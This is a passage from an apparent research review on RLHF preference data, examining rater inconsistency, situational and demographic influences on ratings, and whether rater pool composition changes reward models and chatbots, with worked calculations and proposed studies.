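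Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to rater data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They sort raters' responses into four types, which in their view range from giving no information about values to giving a great deal.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Scores from one rater | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No opinion, only a need to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
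| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a faulty task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Train on it and allow for disagreement |

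These types would affect a reward model differently. Suppose 70% of raters with an opinion prefer the plain condolence note, which gives a reward difference of about 0.85. If 30% of all choices are coin tosses, the plain note still wins, but its share falls to 64% and the difference to about 0.58. If those choices instead always favor the longer draft, the plain note gets 49% and narrowly loses. More data would reduce the random error from coin tosses, but it would only make the learned preference for length more certain.

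If raters favour the right-hand answer, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the right-hand stockings, a developer can randomise the positions so that the habit only adds noise. A preference for longer answers is harder to neutralise, because swapping positions doesn't change which answer is longer.

### The same answer scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their ideas on two datasets that contain repeated or similar items. One is PRISM, in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers. The researchers found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same rater had scored. They counted 136 of these pairs (about 20%) as inconsistent because the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

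That figure overstates how often raters changed their minds, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers. In the other pairs, one answer may have deserved a higher score. In the 44 cases where the request, the answer and the model were all the same, the scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

They classified 25 of the 44 large inconsistencies (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because the sample contains only large inconsistencies, it can't show how common each type is among ratings in general. The researchers also based the classification partly on content. They assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so an inconsistent score for one became a non-attitude almost by definition. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges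 were classified as non-attitudes.

Only four of the 44 cases involved questions about contested values, which worry Ghafouri and colleagues most. The clearest examples of instability therefore come from exchanges that hardly matter for a model's values.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to choices, because raters in both datasets gave scores. A rater who gives "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 may not know what number a good greeting deserves. Choosing between two greetings avoids that problem. If raters don't care which is better, they will choose at random, and over many raters the reward difference will be close to zero, as it should be.

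Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than answering an abstract question, and that many RLHF judgements, particularly those about clear differences in quality, are probably stable. They don't test this claim, but it is plausible. A rater asked to choose between a working program and one that crashes has little need to construct a preference. Their criticism is strongest for judgements about political neutrality, emotional support or harm, where people may agree on the facts and still be unsure what they want.

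### The same request in different words

The second dataset, PluriHarms, asked 100 raters how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged three to be equivalent. For these three pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

Raters' consistency varied widely by subject. Only 5% gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One rater gave one of the reactor requests 100 and the other zero. Most raters probably knew little about reactors and may have responded to whichever words sounded alarming.

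In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to an animal. Raters put the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that these raters had no real attitude. But one researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. A request to "maximize reactor power output" could sound less malicious than one to ignore alarms, even if the result were just as dangerous.

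The researchers say the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, though carelessness might explain some of it. Their own survey adds little evidence because it had only 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points when only the wording changed.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and moves average scores by 13.2 points out of 100.

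Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency without repeating items. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio near one means the theme made no difference to how widely the scores spread. Most raters' ratios averaged below one, so their scores had some structure.

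The researchers split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points, though the paper's summary presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

Each simulated panel had five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters gave a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters on 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 is about 11%, and the 18.6% looks like the two counts added together. Verdicts were most likely to change on requests where raters were already close to evenly divided.

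A more serious problem is that a rater with stable judgement can still have a high ratio. Suppose one rater scores five requests about violence 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how much practical detail each asks for, and would give the same scores next month. Another gives all five about 100. If their scores vary equally across the rest of the dataset, the first rater will have a much higher ratio and look less consistent, though that rater may be making finer distinctions. Strict raters may also look consistent partly because the scale stops at 100. Removing "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove careful ones and make the remaining ratings stricter overall.

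The result does show that a rule for cleaning data can change the values the data represents as well as its quality. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by hiring raters with different traits. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

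A better test would repeat some comparisons. One proposal is to show raters 5 to 8% of items again, after at least 20 others. With 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Repeats would also help distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each one. Raters with firm but opposite preferences will all repeat their first choices. If each rater wavers, picking one of the two answers seven times in ten, the chance of repeating a choice is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Someone choosing at random would repeat a choice 50% of the time, so it takes many repeats to tell a weak preference from none.

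### Different meanings of "helpful"

A rater can be consistent and still interpret the question differently from other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Survey researchers call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

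Suppose a developer asks raters which of two condolence notes to a colleague is more helpful. One rater picks the polished note because it would need less editing, while another picks the plain one because it would comfort the colleague more. The reward model is trained on their choices as if they had disagreed about the notes. But if the developer had asked which note would be more comforting, both might have picked the plain one.

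If raters disagree because they want different things, the developer may need to represent several views or let users choose. If they disagree because they have read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. Repeating the comparison won't help, because each rater will give the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, which means asking for some of the explanations that choices were supposed to make unnecessary. But the developer can ask a much easier question, because a rater who can't say what makes a note comforting can usually say whether they were judging comfort.

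### What the rater's situation adds

Even a clearly worded question may be asked too early. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue that what a value means, how to act on it and how much it matters compared with other values become definite only in a particular situation, so a developer can't collect a finished list of people's values in advance. They draw on feminist philosophy, as the standpoint argument does, and count the user's experience and mood, the surrounding culture and the AI system as parts of the situation.

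In their example, a rater asks a chatbot for advice about stress and sees two answers, one offering practical ways of coping and the other offering sympathy. The rater happens to be under acute stress and picks sympathy. The data records neither the rater's mood nor the reason, so the reward model may learn to favour sympathy even when people need practical advice. The mistake is applying to everyone a choice that was good for that rater on that day.

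The example is hypothetical, and Arzberger and colleagues argue their case without running an experiment. They also accept that situations have a lot in common. Without that overlap, no system could learn from examples. A reward model can pick up some differences between situations from the user's request, since someone who writes "I can't cope any more" probably wants a different answer from someone planning a revision timetable. The argument applies to the differences that the request doesn't reveal.

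They propose asking raters for their reasons and recording more about the situation, then asking real users about their values while they use the system. They cite earlier research in which giving reasons made raters' labels more reliable because it forced raters to reflect. Giving reasons may improve judgements that depend on checking evidence, but it may worsen those that depend on an overall impression, such as matters of taste. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who simply rated the jams.

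*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters who do distressing or exhausting work over a long period may start to prefer answers that offer immediate validation and postpone practical advice. Because many raters work under similar conditions, this change might affect a whole dataset.

Even a small shift in ratings could matter, because training can magnify it. If raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer, that answer's overall share rises by three points. An even split becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of the model producing one answer over another by e^(r/β), where r is the reward difference and β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With a penalty strength of 0.1,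 a reward difference of 0.12 more than triples the odds of the validating answer over the other.

Nobody has tested whether this happens. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses made-up values for the 20% and the 15 points, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people comparing chatbot answers. Its planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, on 200 requests. GPT-4o made the preference judgements for that model's training, so the pilot could show whether the proposed measures work but not whether strained human raters affect a model's style. A direct test would need either companies' private records of what raters had seen and how their choices changed, or an experiment that varied raters' working conditions.

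### How choices compare with expert interviews

Researchers do not appear to have compared rater choices with expert interviews at length, so what follows is an inference from the two literatures.

Choosing between two answers largely avoids only one of the four main criticisms of expert systems, Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell, because raters don't have to state their reasons. The reward model must instead infer those reasons from the answers raters choose and reject. It can do this only if the answers differ in the qualities raters are judging, so if every draft is hollow, more choices won't teach a model to write a sincere one.

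Mittal and Dym's objection to relying on a single expert still applies, but it is easier to address when people only have to choose between two answers. An engineer might spend months interviewing one specialist, while a developer can collect choices from dozens of people in an afternoon. This helps most if the developer keeps each person's choices separate long enough to see where people disagree.

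Forsythe's concern about questioning people away from their work also still applies. Someone who really had to console the colleague might first ask how the family is doing, or visit instead of writing, but a rater choosing between two drafts can do neither. Arzberger and colleagues, working in a different tradition, make much the same criticism of RLHF.

Collins's objection that expertise belongs to a community also still applies. OpenAI's summarisation project came closer than most to answering it. It gave raters a shared chat room and regular feedback, but the community whose standards they learned was the company's research team. New batches of data can keep a model up to date with a community's changing standards only if the raters take part in that community.

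### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test how much tacit judgement a choice captures by comparing how the same people judge the same cases when they choose quickly, when they choose and give reasons, and when they are observed in practice. Nurses who answer patients' messages would be suitable because they have relevant expertise and their work leaves a record.

During an ordinary shift, software would offer a nurse two draft replies to each message. The researchers would record which one she used, how she changed it, and what she looked up or whom she asked before sending it. Some weeks later, she would see the same pairs with names removed, mixed with her colleagues' cases. She would choose a reply quickly for half the pairs and give reasons before choosing for the rest. After another gap, she would judge each pair by the other method. Some pairs would appear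 twice under the same method to measure how often she made the same choice.

Thirty nurses with 40 messages each would make 1,200 decisions per condition. If these were independent, the margin of error on the rate of agreement with practice would be about three percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat larger, because decisions by the same nurse are likely to be related.

If quick choices matched practice nearly as often as nurses matched their own earlier choices, that would suggest that choices capture tacit judgement. If giving reasons lowered the match, the reasons would probably be interfering with judgement, as they seem to have done with the jams. If nurses often reversed their quick choices but not their reasoned ones, many quick choices would be closer to non-attitudes. The researchers could also show the patient's history with half of the later pairs. If agreement with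 practice rose sharply only for those pairs, the problem would be that nurses had too little information about the situation, rather than that they lacked the ability to judge it.

Practice can be wrong too, so the study would need an outcome to check the judgements against, as Goldberg had with diagnoses. This could be whether patients understood the advice or had to write again. The researchers could then train a reward model on each set of judgements and test which model best predicted, for new messages, the replies that helped patients.

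## Do different groups of raters judge differently?

Leaving people out of a rater pool does little harm if they would have made much the same choices as the people in it. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets that Xu and colleagues discuss, raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. These figures don't show whether disagreement follows gender, country or politics, because people in the same group can also disagree.

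Researchers often find gaps when they compare the average ratings of different groups. This seems to conflict with studies finding that a rater's age, gender or race barely helps predict their individual judgements.

### Beliefs and offensive posts

Some of the largest differences on record concern offensive language. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 American workers on MTurk rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swear words. The raters also answered questionnaires about their politics and beliefs. For the prejudiced posts, these traits were related to racism ratings as follows:

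| Rater's trait | Relation to rating the posts as racist | Share of variation, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.53 | 28% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | r = −0.47 | 22% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.44 | 19% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | d = 0.34 | 3% |
| Being Black rather than White | not significant | – |

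The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in raters' average scores associated with the trait. These shares can't be added together because they overlap: people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others. The d for gender is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

Race made a small difference to how offensive the posts seemed. Black raters gave them 3.85 out of 5 on average and White raters 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Because only 13% of the raters were Black, that gap accounts for about 1% of the variation.

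The figures for beliefs are probably a little high for what they seem to measure, because the questionnaire and the ratings partly capture the same opinion. One post played down racism against Black people, and the questionnaire on racist beliefs in effect measures whether the rater does too. Someone who agrees with the post will score high on the questionnaire and see nothing racist in the post. The correlation still matters to developers, because whichever opinion is more common among their raters will decide the label.

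Whether conservatives or liberals judged posts more harshly also depended on the content. Conservatives saw less racism than liberals did in the prejudiced posts but found the swearing more offensive. In a second study, 173 raters judged 571 posts, and conservatives rated those in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. Black and White raters did not differ significantly on these posts in either study. A developer that averaged each group's ratings across all posts might conclude that conservatives and liberals were about equally strict, even though they disagreed about every kind of post.

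### The same conversations, rated by everyone

Most datasets have three to five ratings per item, too few to tell whether groups differ on it. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, chosen for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, to judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a judgement of "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgements of each conversation. About a third of all judgements were "unsafe".

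Agreement within ethnic groups varied. Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure and White raters on two others. *GRASP* (2023) divided the agreement inside a group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as with outsiders. In the DICES data, the ratio was 1.05 for millennials, 1.07 for men, 1.14 for Latine raters and 1.26 for White men. In a second dataset, on offensiveness, the ratio was 0.85 for raters aged 30 to 50, who agreed slightly more with other age groups than with each other.

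These ratios are hard to interpret. A ratio above 1 may mean that a group has a view of its own, or only that raters outside it answer more erratically. The screening may also have affected the ratios, because it removed between 17% and 21% of the Asian, Black, White and multiracial raters but none of the 22 Latine raters, who may have been more careful. A developer also can't tell from a ratio which group is stricter, or by how much.

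Even DICES has too few raters to show whether two groups judge a particular conversation differently. With about 22 raters in each ethnic group, if a third of them call a conversation unsafe, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 28 percentage points. Dividing raters into smaller groups makes the estimates less certain. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) includes an estimate for a rare combination of traits among Latine raters that is close to zero, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.1 and a 51% probability that the effect has the estimated direction.

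The largest gap that Aroyo and colleagues report is between the raters and Google's own safety experts, not between demographic groups. The experts, who write the guidelines for raters, had also labelled the 350 conversations. Their label differed from the raters' majority verdict in 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. On this evidence, replacing the company's experts with members of the public could change the labels considerably, whichever people it hired.

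### Raters in different countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more countries than most collections of preference data. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held six conversations with chatbots: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant scored the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" and continued the conversation with the model that scored highest. The researchers gave no definition of a good answer, because they wanted people's own opinions.

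Background somewhat influenced what people asked about. Of the links between identity and topic that the researchers tested, 11% passed a threshold that about 1% would pass by chance. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region did. Still, most topics attracted a mixture of people. In one cluster of messages asking whether God exists, seven of the writers were religious and seven weren't.

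Preferences between models also varied by place. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. But a ranking can exaggerate small differences in score, and the rankings from random samples of 100 participants varied so much that the top ten models were nearly tied. Most regions also contained few countries. And because participants chose their own topics, a model's rank in a region depends partly on what people there asked it.

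Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues avoided that last problem in *D3CODE* (2024) by giving people the same material. More than 4,000 people in 21 countries, balanced by age and gender, rated how offensive they found over 4,500 online comments. Ratings differed substantially between eight world regions. The researchers also measured participants' moral values, and in a companion paper they found that concern about care (protecting people from harm) and purity helped explain the regional differences. Country may therefore matter partly because it roughly indicates people's beliefs, which were the strongest predictors in the American study too.

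But people within the same region also disagreed a great deal. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 4,554 comments collected by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, each with about 32 ratings. Raters disagreed with the most popular answer 47% of the time on average and were unanimous on only one comment in 200.

### Predicting individuals from their groups

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much a rater's demographic group reveals about their individual judgements. They trained models to predict how particular raters would label toxic comments, then added components that could learn how groups such as women or older people tend to label them. The predictions did not significantly improve. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

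In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict individual raters' subjective judgements of texts on five tasks. Including each rater's demographic traits improved the predictions, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular raters. They learned little about how such traits relate to judgements in general. For example, if only one person in a dataset is a 61-year-old Asian man with a doctorate, his profile identifies him, so a model can use it to learn how he rates.

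In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. One model's instructions included the participant's demographic details and, in half of cases, a summary of their past preferences. Participants scored it 3.6 points out of 100 lower than a generic model. Much of that gap seems to come from its shorter answers, so the result doesn't show that demographic details are misleading, but they evidently didn't help much.

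A model trained on each person's own earlier scores did better, but it was only 1.5 points ahead of one trained on everybody's scores together. Changing tastes are an unlikely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour still reflected their preferences. People's judgements are also inconsistent, which limits how well any method could predict them. When participants both scored and ranked the same four models, they gave the same model the top score and the top rank only 69% of the time.

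The most direct evidence that different groups judge similarly comes from *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday advice. A language model wrote 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and ten raters from a pool of 550 judged each one. In one dilemma, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit the fear to an equally frightened team, and 90% of raters advised hiding it. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the option that showed empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or control of emotions.

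The groups made similar choices. Raters from England, the US and elsewhere all chose the empathetic option 42% of the time. Women chose it slightly less often than men (41% and 43%). The largest gap between groups of any size was six percentage points, also on empathy, between raters aged 18 to 34 (47%) and those aged 45 to 54 (41%).

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because each rate is an average over hundreds of dilemmas. Suppose younger raters choose empathy 20 percentage points more often than older raters in dilemmas about work, and 20 points less often in dilemmas about family. If there are equally many of each, the two age groups will have the same overall rate despite disagreeing in every dilemma. Sap and colleagues found a reversal of this kind between conservatives and liberals. Ten raters are too few to compare groups on a single dilemma, and 93% of the ratings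 came from people in the US and England, so the study provides little evidence about the rest of the world.

### Why a weak predictor can still shift an average

Suppose two groups of equal size score a chatbot's answer for harm from 0 to 100. Group A averages 50 and group B averages 56, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20. The overall average is 53, so each group's average is three points from it. The share of the variation that group membership explains is:

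3² / (3² + 20²) = 9 / 409 ≈ 2%

If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of group B will give a higher score than a random member of group A only about 58% of the time. Knowing a person's group would reduce the typical error in guessing their score from 20.2 points to 20.0. Orlikowski and colleagues' models could easily have missed an improvement that small.

A developer that hires only from group A will get an average of about 50, three points below the average for the whole population. If its users all belong to group B, the error is six points. As with any pool that leaves people out, hiring more raters from group A won't correct this.

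Small differences between groups matter most when an answer scores near the cutoff for blocking. If the developer blocks answers that most raters score above 53, group A would let this one through, with 44% scoring it that high, and group B would block it, with 56%. The groups differ proportionately more in how often they give extreme scores. About 2.3% of group A and 4.5% of group B would score the answer above 90, or 3.4% of the whole population, so hiring only from group A would lose about a third of the strong objections. If an answer averaged 10 or 95, a six-point difference would rarely change the decision.

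The figures are invented but realistic. The gap of 0.30 standard deviations matches the one Sap and colleagues found between Black and White raters when they rated how offensive prejudiced posts were. The gaps for beliefs were considerably larger.

However, a difference in harm scores may not carry over to preference data. If group B scores every answer six points higher for harm than group A, the two groups will still rank any two answers in the same order, and a reward model would learn the same thing from either group's choices. Choices differ only if the groups disagree about which answer is worse. Evidence that one group is stricter is therefore more relevant to a safety filter with a cutoff than to a reward model that learns from comparisons. Sap and colleagues' reversals are more worrying for a reward model, because liberals and conservatives might well disagree about whether a prejudiced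 post or a vulgar one is worse.

Using real preferences from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had different samples of participants choose their favourite of the 21 models, then checked how well each choice suited everyone else. In the American sample, the model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the whole population less well than the one chosen by 100 people from the representative sample. The model chosen by 100 white participants was better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white.

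### Which traits and topics matter

Raters' beliefs about the subject they are judging seem to affect their ratings most. Political leaning is a useful predictor partly because it summarises many of those beliefs, while gender, age and ethnicity usually reveal less. Country can also make a large difference, at least in judgements of offensiveness. An employer hiring people to judge racist language would therefore learn more about how they will rate by asking a few questions about racism and free speech than by balancing ages and genders, although asking job applicants about their politics raises other problems.

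Ordinary quotas also omit experience of harm. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random online comment toxic. Young adults and LGBTQ+ people, two groups at greater risk of harassment, were also more likely to do so. Aroyo and colleagues cite similar research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from people who belonged to neither group. The ratings alone can't show whether someone who has received threats is recognising one that others read as a joke or seeing one where none exists.

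People agree much more about the importance of some qualities than of others. In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26, as some people cared very much and others hardly at all. A developer who relies on a narrow pool of raters is therefore less likely to misjudge whether an answer is clear than how it should discuss religion.

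People also disagree more about some kinds of harm than others. In the datasets that Lai and colleagues reanalysed, about six people rated each post on a five-point scale for either violence or hate speech. They were unanimous on 36% of the violence posts but only 2% of the hate speech posts. The comparison is a little unfair because Sap and colleagues, who collected the hate speech ratings, deliberately chose two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. Five-point ratings also give people more ways to disagree than a choice between two answers.

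Most of this research asked people how offensive or unsafe something was, so it provides little evidence about whether groups prefer different answers to ordinary requests. A Brazilian and a Canadian who disagree about an insult may still choose the same explanation of compound interest. The exceptions are PRISM and a few others, such as the five-country dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

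### Who joins a paid panel

Quotas can set how many people from each group take part, but not which people. PRISM could require an equal number of men and women from Mexico, but it couldn't include anyone who spoke only Spanish, because the whole study was in English. Participants also had to be on Prolific and willing to spend about 70 minutes talking to chatbots for £9 an hour. In late 2023, 84% of them had already used a language model, directly or inside another product. They may not be typical of their country, even if their age and gender are.

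For the US and UK, Kirk and colleagues bought samples of 300 people that Prolific had matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this. Prolific didn't offer matched samples for other countries. The researchers set up 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most workers wouldn't dominate, but the dataset as a whole still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

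Weighting can't fully fix this. If a panel has only five women over 65 from a country, a developer can give their answers more weight, but the answers still come from five women who do paid surveys online. Sap and colleagues screened MTurk workers for political diversity and still had about twice as many liberals (59%) as conservatives (29%). The conservatives who work on MTurk may also differ from those who don't, and adjusting for party or ideology wouldn't reveal such a difference.

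Recruiting through online panels probably makes countries look more alike than they are, because every participant has an internet connection, reads English and does the same kind of casual work. This is a guess, and testing it would require a comparison with people outside the panels.

### Sampling people who don't rate for a living

To settle the dispute, a study would need to have people from many groups judge the same pairs of chatbot answers, and to recruit them some other way than through paid-task websites. Researchers could draw 400 adults at random in each of eight countries, from population registers or address lists, and work in the national languages. They would lend equipment to people who had none and keep following up with those who didn't reply, because the people who are hard to reach may be the ones who judge differently.

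Each person would judge 30 pairs, which would take an hour at the typical pace of DICES's raters. Six pairs would come from each of five areas: everyday tasks, personal advice, politics, religion and potentially harmful requests. Participants would score both answers from 0 to 100, so the researchers could distinguish a group that is stricter about everything from one that prefers a different answer. A few pairs would appear twice to measure how consistent each person's judgements were. Afterwards, participants would answer questions about their politics, the beliefs most relevant to the tasks and any experience of harassment or discrimination.

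With 400 people per country, the researchers could compare two groups of 200 in each, divided by politics, for example. If the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between the groups would have a margin of error of about four points for each pair of answers. The researchers would probably detect a six-point gap, and could see whether it changed direction between pairs, rather than relying on an overall average. Paying 3,200 people for an hour at PRISM-X's rate of £12 would cost about £38,000, although finding them would cost far more.

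The researchers would also give the same pairs to 400 members of a paid online panel in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education. If the panel's preferences matched those of the random sample, developers could keep using panels and concentrate on choosing the right quotas. If adding questions about beliefs brought the two groups' preferences closer together, developers should set quotas for those beliefs too. If panel members in Mexico and Poland resembled each other more than they resembled their compatriots, recruiting online in more countries would add less diversity than one would expect from the number of countries.

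## Does the make-up of the pool change the trained model?

Differences between groups of raters matter to users only if they affect the trained model. A reward model may average them out, and pretraining text may shape a chatbot's answers more than raters do. Most research on this question has compared finished models with public opinion. These comparisons can show whose views a model's answers resemble, but not whether raters caused the resemblance. Testing that requires retraining the model with different raters.

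### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. The questions came from Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Because Pew records its respondents' backgrounds, the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

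A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so they used the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on instead of asking the models to write answers. They left out refusals and scaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. They treated a model that gave A 60% and B 40% like a population split 60 to 40.

Most of the options had an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all". The researchers calculated how many steps along this scale the model's probability would have to move, on average, to match people's answers:

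match = 1 − (average steps) / (number of options − 1)

Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four ordered options. A model that puts all its probability on the most popular option is off by one step on average and scores 0.67. A model that gives each option 25% is off by half a step and scores 0.83. The measure penalises certainty even when the model picks the most popular answer.

This helps to explain the results. The table shows two of OpenAI's base models, which had learned only from internet text, and two that it had tuned with human feedback:

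| Political group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | ada (base) | text-ada-001 (tuned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.811 | 0.702 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.810 | 0.707 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.822 | 0.706 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.798 | 0.696 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.688 |

The tuned models matched every group less well than the base models did, probably in part because they were more certain. Text-davinci-003, for example, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. But its match score was 0.111 lower than davinci's for very conservative people and only 0.053 lower for liberals, so certainty can't be the only reason. The smaller pair of models shows no such tilt. Santurkar and colleagues found that the people the tuned models matched best were more liberal, educated and wealthy than those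 the base models matched best.

The raters' backgrounds may not explain why models trained on human feedback differ from the others. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered a survey had degrees, but few were American, and the nine models also differed in their data and training methods. All nine matched some groups poorly, including widowed people and those aged 65 or older, and raters can't have caused this in the models that weren't trained on human feedback.

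### Comparing reward models with the same polls

A reward model learns directly from judgements of answers, so it should be a better place to look for raters' influence than a finished chatbot. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with Pew's respondents and with the participants in PRISM, the large international collection of ratings described earlier. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, then converted these scores, or rewards, into percentages. With two possible answers, the conversion is the Bradley–Terry formula, so rewards of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%.

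How well a reward model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. For PRISM's participants as a whole, scores ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver model to 0.93 for Pythia 7B. But the reward models tended to match the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups in Pew's polls. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were worse at matching some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

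The education result is the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for tuned chatbots. Both results could be right, since the models were different, but the method may also explain some of the difference. A reward model that scores all the options about equally will produce nearly even percentages, which will best match the groups whose answers are most divided. People at each political extreme probably agree with one another more, which would explain why the reward models matched them poorly.

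The differences between reward models are also hard to interpret because rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every reward changes the 73% above to 88% and alters the match with public opinion. But a developer who also doubled the penalty for moving away from the original model would get the same chatbot.

Elle also tried steering the reward models by adding a description of a person, such as an instruction to answer as if female. This had little effect, and most of the reward models matched the target group better without the description. Two became more likely to reward stereotyped sentences. On this evidence, mostly from 2024, a developer can't make up for a narrow pool by telling the reward model whom to represent.

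Elle did not vary the raters, so the shared ranking of groups could have causes other than who the raters were. The reward models learned from different datasets, and at least one, UltraRM, learned partly from another AI model's judgements.

### A panel chosen by lot

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did vary the raters. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They drew a panel from the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable ratings, using quotas to make it resemble American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet every quota to within 10% had 145 members.

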